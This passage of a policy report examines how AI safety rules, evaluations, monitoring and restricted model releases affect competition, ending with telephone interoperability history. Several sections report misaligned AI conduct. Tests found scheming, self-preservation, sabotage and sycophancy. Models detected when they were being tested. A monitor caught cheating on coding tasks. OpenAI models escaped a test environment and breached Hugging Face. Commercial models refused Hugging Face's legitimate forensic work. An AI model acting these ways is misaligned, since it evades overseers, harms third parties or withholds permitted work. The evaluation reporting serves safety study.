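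Narrower laws protect new companies at some risk to everyone else. Provos points out that two equally capable models could face different rules because one came from a richer company. California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### When the incumbent faces stricter safety demands

Unequal safety demands could make it easier for new developers to enter the market than it would be with no safety demands. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, show this in a mathematical model of an incumbent and an entrant. They assume the incumbent suffers more reputational damage from unsafe behaviour, either because the public watches it more closely or because regulation targets large developers.

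In the model, an AI system is a linear formula that turns an input into an answer. One formula gives the most useful answers, another gives the safest, and their answers partly differ. Each company labels a fraction α of its training examples with the useful answers and the rest with the safe ones, then fits a single formula to the mixture. Its safety violation is the average squared distance between its answers and the safest ones. This must stay below a limit τ, which is stricter for the incumbent. Users choose the more useful system.

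Let L be the average squared disagreement between the two ideal formulas. An incumbent with unlimited data ends up with a weighted average of them, so its safety violation is α²L and its loss of usefulness is (1 − α)²L. It raises α until the safety violation reaches the limit. That leaves a loss of usefulness equal to

G = (√L − √τ)²

More data cannot reduce this loss, because it comes from the safety limit. An entrant with no safety limit labels every example with the useful answer, and its error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is its number of examples and ν measures how quickly data helps. It matches the incumbent when that error has fallen to G, so the number of examples it needs is about

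N = G^(−1/ν)

multiplied by some constant. The entrant can therefore catch up with a finite amount of data even though the incumbent has an infinite amount.

Suppose L is 1 and the incumbent's limit is 0.64. The incumbent then labels 80% of its data for usefulness, and G is 0.04. If the limit loosens to 0.81, the share rises to 90% and G falls to 0.01. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν to be 0.34, an estimate from real language models. At that value, the entrant needs roughly 59 times as much data under the looser limit. Strict safety demands on the incumbent alone thus make entry far easier, but the entrant that benefits has a safety violation of 1, well above the incumbent's limit.

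The results change when the incumbent's data is limited too. If the incumbent has a small dataset, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent. In a middle range, when the incumbent has ten times more data, the entrant needs only about 5.6 times more. Beyond that range, extra data for the incumbent hardly increases how much the entrant needs.

If the entrant also has a safety limit, its advantage depends on how much looser that limit is than the incumbent's. Each company loses some usefulness to its limit, even with unlimited data, and the entrant can exploit the gap between the two losses. Halving the gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly 8 when the gap is large and by more than 15 when it is smaller. If the limits are equal, there is no gap, and the entrant can never match an incumbent that has unlimited data.

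Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this kind of entry leads to a race to the bottom on safety. Their model leaves out customers who care about safety. If hospitals refuse any system that fails a safety test, Pellow gains little from the public's indifference to its mistakes. The model also leaves out the cost of computing power and whether an entrant survives after entering the market.

The state laws would have this effect only indirectly. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for their AI models. It would help entrants in the way the model describes only if publicity or the threat of fines led large developers to make their AI models somewhat less useful in order to make them safer.

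### Letting AI do the compliance work

An exemption stops helping a company once it grows, but cheaper compliance would still help. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will make compliance cheaper. AI systems could run evaluations, attack other models to find their weaknesses, watch for incidents, file transparency reports and write to regulators. Other requirements would stay expensive, because AI agents working on computers cannot guard a data centre, replace a red team that has to be human, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release.

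The paper proposes that some laws take effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with them. Its example is a ban on exporting certain models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Checking whether a model would give such help currently requires human experts, whom a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify the covered models with error rates of no more than 1%. The system would have to be available to every regulated firm on fair and non-discriminatory terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation.

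Such a condition would limit the cost for companies of every size. The paper acknowledges that it could also leave the public unprotected if dangerous models arrived before the tools to check them.

Entrants would get the same tools only if the owners had a duty or an incentive to sell them. The paper's example includes a duty of fair access and a maximum price, but an ordinary market might have neither. The best compliance tools will probably run on the best models, which belong to incumbents. Garrick could use its newest tool internally and sell Pellow last year's version, or nothing.

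The paper also suggests that if a company used an approved tool properly, regulators could inspect it less often or presume that it had complied. Companies would then find it hard to do without an approved tool. If Garrick offered the only one, and nobody else could build another at a similar cost, Garrick would have a moat. The paper proposes that regulators start such a scheme only when several vendors qualify. Regulators would also need to check what the vendors' tools run on, because Garrick would still be in control if they all depended on its model.

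## Private and shared safety evaluations

Most of the compliance tools that Pellow might buy from Garrick would run evaluations. Pellow could also build its own. The difficulty would depend on which part of an evaluation it lacks. Garrick's drug-misuse test, for example, has six parts.

| Part | What Garrick has | What Pellow can get |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Questions drawn from five years of attempted misuse | Public questions for nothing, realistic or dangerous ones at high cost |
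| Harness | Its own software | Free equivalents |
| Elicitation | Staff who know how to draw out a model's full abilities | Published advice and whatever skill it can hire |
| Grader | A model that decides which answers are harmful | A similar model, often rented from a larger developer |
| Computing power | Its own data centres | Rented capacity |
| Access to the model | Everything, including unfinished versions | Everything for its own model, only the public version of Garrick's |

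Testers can easily overlook elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail a task only because the tester phrased it badly, so a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. This guidance comes from nine countries and the European Union, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Garrick's staff learn their own model's quirks while they train it, which Pellow can't learn from anything it downloads.

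Language models now do much of the grading, and some are far better at it than others. Anthropic compared 11 of them on 40 conversations that its researchers had scored by hand. A score of 1 would mean that a model ranked the conversations exactly as the researchers did. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.47, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, scored 0.23. The sample is small, and newer models have come out since. Still, a company that refused to pay to use a competitor's model might have had to accept much worse grading.

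Even governments don't get equal access to all models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Claude models and GPT-5. The institute could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.

### What a private test gives its owner

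A developer with its own tests can test a model during training and fix the faults before outsiders see them. Some developers write private tests simply because the public ones have become too easy. In July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. Cisco wasn't shutting anyone out, but a customer can't easily repeat an internal test on a competitor's model.

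The owner also chooses which failures count and which results to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, argued in a keynote that when companies write and grade their own tests, the results can be biased and hard to apply elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes the keynote.

A private test would be worth most to its owner if a regulator adopted it. Developers already offer their methods as a basis for rules. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended ways for outsiders to test frontier models, which OpenAI hoped would inform new standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what testers should disclose, including the harness, the elicitation methods and the resources available to them. A rule based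 on this list would favour companies that already keep such records, but any developer could comply without OpenAI's permission.

A rule that named Garrick's drug test would be different, because only Garrick could run it. So far, none of the three state laws requires passing a particular company's test, so a private evaluation fails the first condition for a moat unless buyers insist on it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

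In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, so neither had to hand over its questions. Both relaxed some safeguards on their own models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
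|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | Users try to extract a hidden password or talk the model out of a rule | Claude models about as good as o3, or slightly better |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training | Claude models generally weaker than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
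| Scheming | 13 simulated jobs that tempt the model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

Anthropic tested for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs.

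On the factual questions about real people, the Claude models made very few false statements because they often declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more wrong ones, so which ranks higher depends on whether a company counts errors or correct answers. Grading also affected the results. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

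OpenAI had also built many of the tests around its own models' weaknesses. For one test of conflicting instructions, people had found conversations that could mislead particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed them to Claude. The test would have missed weaknesses specific to Claude, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well, and it did. A private test can overstate the safety of a competitor's model as easily as that of its owner's, so the results may not show a buyer which model is safer.

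The exercise covered only released models, and GPT-5 came out too late to be included. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of antitrust regulators, who are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to say clearly that good-faith safety research is acceptable.

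TechBriefly reported that Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, citing terms of service that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests. A company that tests a competitor's model through the competitor's service can lose access at any time.

### Inspect, Petri and Bloom

OpenAI concluded that more shared testing software would make such exercises easier. The British institute had released free testing software, Inspect, in 2024. It gives a model tasks and tools, runs the model's code in an isolated environment and displays the results, according to OECD's *Inspect*. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a companion library with dozens of ready-made tests of coding, cybersecurity and other abilities. In a funding request on Manifund, the library's maintainers say its users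 include the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They say that without the library, testers would have to rely on research code that nobody keeps up to date.

Inspect runs a test that somebody has already designed. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the design as well. Anthropic had used similar automated auditors in the exercise with OpenAI.

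A Petri audit starts from a short instruction in plain English, called a seed. One seed describes a user who is entering a manic episode and wants support for reckless plans. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses this seed to explain how three AI models work together. The auditor model invents the user, who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. It also writes background instructions for the target, the model being tested, and sends the opening message. The target sees only an ordinary conversation. If the scenario calls for tools such as email, the auditor makes up their results.

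After each reply, the auditor chooses its next move. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch, so it can check whether the target is still cautious when the request is worded differently.

The judge model then reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing specific messages as evidence. In the example, a target that ends up planning the trip gets a 6 for sycophancy. The judge also scores the audit, because the other scores are meaningless if the auditor runs the scenario badly.

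In its first published comparison, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional and noted that Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which makes its good score harder to interpret. Because Petri is open, sceptics don't have to take the ranking on trust and can repeat the comparison with other scenarios and another company's model as the judge.

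Anthropic's next tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes scenarios, runs them with the model and scores the results. Anthropic tested Bloom by instructing Claude models to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine of the ten cases.

Anthropic also used Bloom to compare models from six developers, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator. Claude models did best overall. Favouritism seems a less likely explanation because Opus 4.1 gave itself one of the worst scores for self-preservation, finding the behaviour in 85% of its own conversations.

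In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to detect that they were being tested. In May, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to an independent nonprofit that also maintains Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0 came out at the same time, with an add-on called Dish that can run audits inside the software that surrounds a model in real use.

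Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The British institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic said it gave Petri away so that people would see the results as neutral. Anyone could already download Petri before the transfer, so Anthropic could hardly have withheld it from competitors. The transfer matters more for who chooses the built-in scenarios and scoring rules. If regulators ever adopt Petri's defaults, those choices will affect every developer, so it is better that no developer makes them alone.

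### Keeping test questions secret

Open evaluation tools usually publish their test questions, and developers can train models on them. A model may then score well without having the ability or restraint the test is supposed to measure. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

Other questions are dangerous because they or their answers explain how to make a pathogen or break into a computer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes openness by default, with enough detail for others to repeat a test where feasible. It also allows what UK AISI's summary calls "selective disclosure", in which testers would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak techniques.

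Neither reason for secrecy requires a developer to own the questions, so a public institute could hold them. But a model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every question the institute sends. The institute would have to run the model on its own machines or get an enforceable promise that the developer won't store the questions or train on them. It could also replace questions regularly and publish the harmless old ones, so that developers could challenge flawed ones.

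If an evaluation's questions have definite right answers, its holder can publish the questions and keep only the answers private. That works for a chemistry exam but not for a test of whether a model will refuse a request, because everybody already knows the right answer.

Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, so a tester does not need to keep a fixed set of questions. The tester can publish the description of the behaviour, the examples and the settings without revealing the next set of questions. A developer could still train its model to avoid the behaviour in general, but the test is meant to encourage that for behaviours like sycophancy. The approach is much less suitable for dangerous science, because the model that writes the questions would need the knowledge that the tester is trying to keep secret.

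### What free software leaves to pay for

A full Petri run uses more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each and takes a few hours. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* warns of "a non-trivial API spend", meaning the bill for using other companies' models. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* says the auditor typically uses the most tokens, because it processes the full conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads 465,000 tokens over 30 turns and about 79 million over 170 scenarios, which would cost roughly $400 at an assumed $5 per million tokens. Even with the judge's tokens and several repeat runs, Pellow would pay a few thousand dollars. Free software has removed most of the barrier to testing for behaviour such as sycophancy or deception.

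Pellow would still need to rent a good judge, and the owner might restrict how Pellow uses it. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, which a safety test is bound to do. Anthropic also bans using Claude to improve competing products, so it might object if Pellow retrained its model to fix faults that a Claude judge had found. Pellow could switch to another judge, but that judge might be less accurate.

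Tests of dangerous abilities cost far more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would stop qualifying for the test once somebody published it.

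One frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself. If that works, the companies with the strongest models can also make the hardest test questions most cheaply, and a free harness does not reduce that advantage.

Independent testers have a different problem, which is that they often can't get enough access to the model. Some told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to test before a release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Suppose a tester can get 10 answers a minute, or 14,400 a day. A full Petri run needs at most 5,100 answers and would finish in under nine hours. A hacking test with 1,000 attempts of 200 steps each needs 200,000 answers and would take about two weeks. More computers wouldn't help the tester, because the developer sets the limit.

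Developers give this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to "stay on their good side". Pellow doesn't need anybody's goodwill to test its own model, but limits on testing Garrick's may hurt it indirectly. A hospital that wants to know whether Pellow's model is as safe as Garrick's next one needs someone to test both equally thoroughly, and Garrick can prevent that by giving testers only two days with its model.

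Some limits have a safety purpose. Testers often need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and a developer has good reason to check their security before handing it over. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during tests at two outside partners. But the need for a security check doesn't explain why an approved tester should get only a few days of access.

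Anthropic's legislative proposal includes an option to block a model whose evaluator was rushed, which would put pressure on developers to give evaluators enough time. Evaluators would still need money for computing. Philanthropy pays for some independent testing, but a proposal published in Tech Policy Press calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient. That proposal would have frontier developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Testers would then depend less on any single developer, but still on developers as a group.

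## Monitoring systems and restricted access to models

No evaluation covers everything that users will try, so developers also monitor their models after release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the safeguards for a model that the company introduced in June 2026. OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain requests. While the model writes an answer, classifiers (AI systems that sort text into categories) check the output for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a classifier flags something serious, the model pauses while a larger model reviews the whole conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. OpenAI may then review other conversations from the same account, because a question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it.

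Anthropic's system is similar, but according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about a dangerous subject, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. The classifiers also screen for attempts to train new models on Claude's answers (distillation). This screening protects the public from copies without safeguards and Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

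More traffic helps some parts of a monitoring system more than others.

| Part | What more traffic adds |
|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Real attacks and real false alarms to learn from |
| Account checks | Longer histories, and links between accounts |
| Usage logs | A record of attacks spread over many requests |
| Human review | Experience, but also more cases to read |

### What a provider learns from its traffic

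Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It says it won't train new Claude models on this data, but will use it to find new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the requests that triggered them were harmless.

A small company can study false alarms almost as well as a large one. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, a provider needs about 380,000 harmless requests, which Pellow's hospitals could generate in a few weeks. The provider's staff need to read only the few hundred requests that the classifier flagged.

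Rare attacks, however, are easier to study with more traffic. Suppose one conversation in ten million contains a new kind of attack. With a billion conversations a month, Garrick sees a hundred examples a month, enough to start training a classifier. Pellow, with a million conversations a month, sees one example every ten months. Pellow also has fewer attacks to stop, but a single serious one could be enough to ruin the company.

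Computing power can replace some of the missing data. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. Pellow could afford that, though it is a fixed cost. Outsiders can't easily judge how much live traffic adds to a search like this.

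A provider can also lose customers by keeping the data. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that scans for misuse across related conversations without retaining business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day, a member of Anthropic's technical staff said the company was preparing to let customers hold the data themselves, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Both companies' willingness to give up some control over traffic data suggests that it is not a decisive advantage.

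### What keeps a customer from leaving

A hospital that stores its own logs can keep them when it changes provider. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says this option will arrive in phases from autumn 2026. However, Anthropic still supplies the monitoring software. A hospital that moved from Garrick to Pellow on similar terms would have its old logs but no software to read them. It would also have to rewrite its rules about what staff may ask and retrain the people who answer alerts. If the switch cost $300,000 and Pellow were $100,000 a year cheaper, the hospital would take three years to recover the money.

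Garrick has a more durable advantage in its model's internal reasoning, which it can read in full and may hide from everyone else. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. Garrick has a legitimate reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it. But an independent company monitoring the model for the hospital would then see only the model's answers and actions, and would probably do worse than Garrick's own product.

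This hardly affects Pellow as a developer, because Pellow can read its own model's reasoning. Sellers of independent monitoring software are at a disadvantage, and the hospital loses an outside check on Garrick.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Developers can also restrict who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

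Anthropic chose the partners, but the US government soon had a say. The White House opposed adding about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because of the damage an attack could do, and it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

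A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its partners. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 does the security work that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model. On 12 June the company suspended both because of a government export-control order. The order lasted 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Access widened again on 21 August, about four and a half months after the first partners started. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that ordinary business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't give the model other instructions. By November, security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2 directly, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Mythos 5.2 cost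 68% less than Mythos Preview.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI had less control over its restricted release. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, the first such government request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Around 20 companies got access on 26 June. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

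OpenAI objected publicly that the restriction kept the best tools from defenders and developers, and said it should not become the usual procedure. The Commerce Department approved a general release after the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the twenty partners. OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted the restriction as a moat, though a partner could still have benefited from the early access.

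### The case for waiting and the cost to outsiders

The security argument for a restricted release is that it gives defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. A flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic says that checking and repairing them now takes longer than finding them. If everyone had received Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could have found many of the same flaws before they were fixed. The British government wrote in April that its AI Security Institute had never assessed a model as capable of attack as Mythos Preview, according to Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

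A limited release may also delay copying. Just Security points out that an open-weight copy made by distillation would lack the provider's classifiers and monitoring. But the delay may be short. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, says China's Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Fable.

Madhavi Singh argued against Project Glasswing in ProMarket on competition grounds. She said Google could secure its browser while smaller browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. She warned that the arrangement might amount to an illegal refusal by competitors to deal with outsiders, and that the partners' shared practices could become industry standards. She also noted that OpenAI once withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms never occurred.

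Outsiders thought access was worth having. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. The Gulf Times reported that some banks asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley soon confirmed that they had access too. European officials worried that American firms would learn of weaknesses first, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said everyone was trying to get access, but he thought it right to limit access for now.

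None of this shows that a partner won customers from an outsider. Some of the benefit spread to outsiders, since a fix to widely used open-source software protects everyone who installs it. But Singh's example is a good one, because a fix to Google's browser does nothing for a smaller browser with different code. The restriction also encouraged competition. The French developer Mistral began work on a security product for banks without access to Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos*.

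Mythos meets two conditions of the three-part test, at least for a while. A small security firm couldn't build an equivalent, and Anthropic could refuse to supply the firm with Mythos. The remaining condition, that firms be required to use the model, isn't met because no law obliges them to and buyers have other options. That could change if insurers refused to cover a hospital unless a model of this class had scanned its software. Anthropic would then be supplying security firms while competing with them through Claude Security. *AI Neutrality* (2026) warns that a dominant provider in such a position can cut off or slow down customers once they become competitors.

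The security argument justifies vetting applicants but not preferring large ones. A small browser maker with well-protected computers is no more likely to leak the model than a large one, although an attack on its browser would hurt fewer people. Singh proposes that companies ask the US Department of Justice to review such arrangements in advance, including how long the exclusivity lasts and what partners may use the model for. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months. Much of Project Glasswing's exclusivity would then have ended before the department answered, though Singh notes that it moved faster for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

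### Hugging Face's forensic work

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. It needed AI for urgent security work, but commercial models would not do it. The intruder was a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that it had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, and that they had escaped the test environment to steal the answers. These models were able to do real damage, whereas GPT-2's danger is open to dispute.

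Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Because the model ran locally, no stolen credentials left the company's systems during this analysis.

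The disclosure doesn't name the commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that a later report from Hugging Face named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the breach.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Rob T. Lee, who helped write an industry post-mortem, gave the same advice on the website of the training organisation SANS: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A hospital with no AI engineers would struggle to follow this advice, and would probably have to rely on a security firm that already had such a model ready.

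Open-weight models thus limit how much a provider can gain by restricting access, but only after a delay. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates this delay at four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten in 2025. Nvidia argues for open weights partly on the grounds that defenders can run the models themselves. Amodei objects that nobody can recall or update a model's weights after release. Both have money at stake, as Axios observes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

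### Free classifiers and moderation tools

Pellow could build its monitoring system on Llama Guard, a language model Meta released in 2023 that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. In Meta's tests on two public collections of messages, it matched or beat the moderation services then available, including OpenAI's. Those collections contain mostly hateful, sexual or otherwise toxic text, so the result is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard would recognise an expert planning a cyberattack.

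OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works from a written policy that the user supplies. A hospital could write its own rules about drug doses and change them the next day without retraining the model. In OpenAI's tests, it applied several policies at once more accurately than the closed model GPT-5. But OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better. Garrick's traffic provides that kind of collection, while Pellow would have to pay people to produce it.

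The nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) works on the software around the classifiers. It started in 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI and Discord, and its free tools include a system that Discord built for investigating suspicious activity. These projects give Pellow a version of most parts of a monitoring system, but not a record of recent attacks, which companies are slower to share, partly for fear of antitrust law.

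### Who owns the testing tools

Independent vendors sell tools that work with any developer's model, and larger companies have been buying these vendors. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business customers. Both companies promised to keep the free version open source.

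Security firms had already begun buying AI security companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera the same year. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which now had testing businesses, later gained early access to Mythos as launch partners in Project Glasswing.

An open licence gives users some protection after a sale. Anyone may keep using the published Promptfoo code or develop it further under another name, and the same is true of LLM Guard, a free filter that Protect AI had published. But neither licence obliges the new owner to add the latest attacks to the free version, and OpenAI could reserve them for Frontier. A hospital might also hesitate to use an OpenAI-maintained tool to compare OpenAI's model with Pellow's. Anthropic avoided that problem with Petri by giving it to a nonprofit two months after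 OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal.

Customers of a closed tool have fewer options when its vendor shuts it down. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, which sold software for testing and managing AI applications. Humanloop shut down its service the following month, and its customers had to move their tests elsewhere.

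## Interoperability rules where incumbents cited safety

For most of the twentieth century, Americans had only one national telephone network, and its operator, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), decided what they could attach to it. AT&T said that other firms' equipment would harm the network. Regulators eventually overrode the objection with an interoperability rule that addressed the possible harms one by one. Carmakers and Apple have since raised similar objections, which have proved harder to settle.

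### A plastic cup and a radio

The Hush-A-Phone was a plastic funnel that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece and stopped people nearby from overhearing. About 40,000 were in use in 1950, alongside 35 million of AT&T's telephones. AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with regulators, banned every attachment the company hadn't supplied, and AT&T warned Hush-A-Phone users that it might cut off their service. The manufacturer brought the case by complaining to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948, as Tran explains in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, though in a popular version of the story AT&T sued the manufacturer.

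The FCC took seven years to decide. It found that the cup did not physically damage the network but made speech a little harder to understand, so it let the ban stand. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956, pointing out that a caller could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T allowed. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental." AT&T read the ruling narrowly and kept its ban on anything that made an electrical connection.

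The Carterfone made no such connection, but AT&T threatened to disconnect its buyers too. It was a cradle with a microphone and a speaker that passed sound between a telephone handset and a two-way radio, so that someone at an oil rig could talk to someone in town. According to *The Unraveling, Part 2*, a history of the period, it cost $248 to buy, while AT&T leased mobile telephones for $50 to $60, offered them in only about a third of the country and sometimes kept customers waiting for years. The Carterfone's buyers did also need access to a radio tower.

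AT&T told the FCC that the Carterfone's maker was an unstable firm, that the device wasn't useful, and that customers would blame the telephone company when the device failed. The FCC had accepted similar arguments in the 1940s and 1950s, according to Temin's *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* This time Bernard Strassburg, the official in charge of telephone regulation, wanted AT&T to explain exactly how the device would damage the network. AT&T could not, and in June 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The telephone companies were free to propose new tariffs with technical standards.

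### AT&T's protective device

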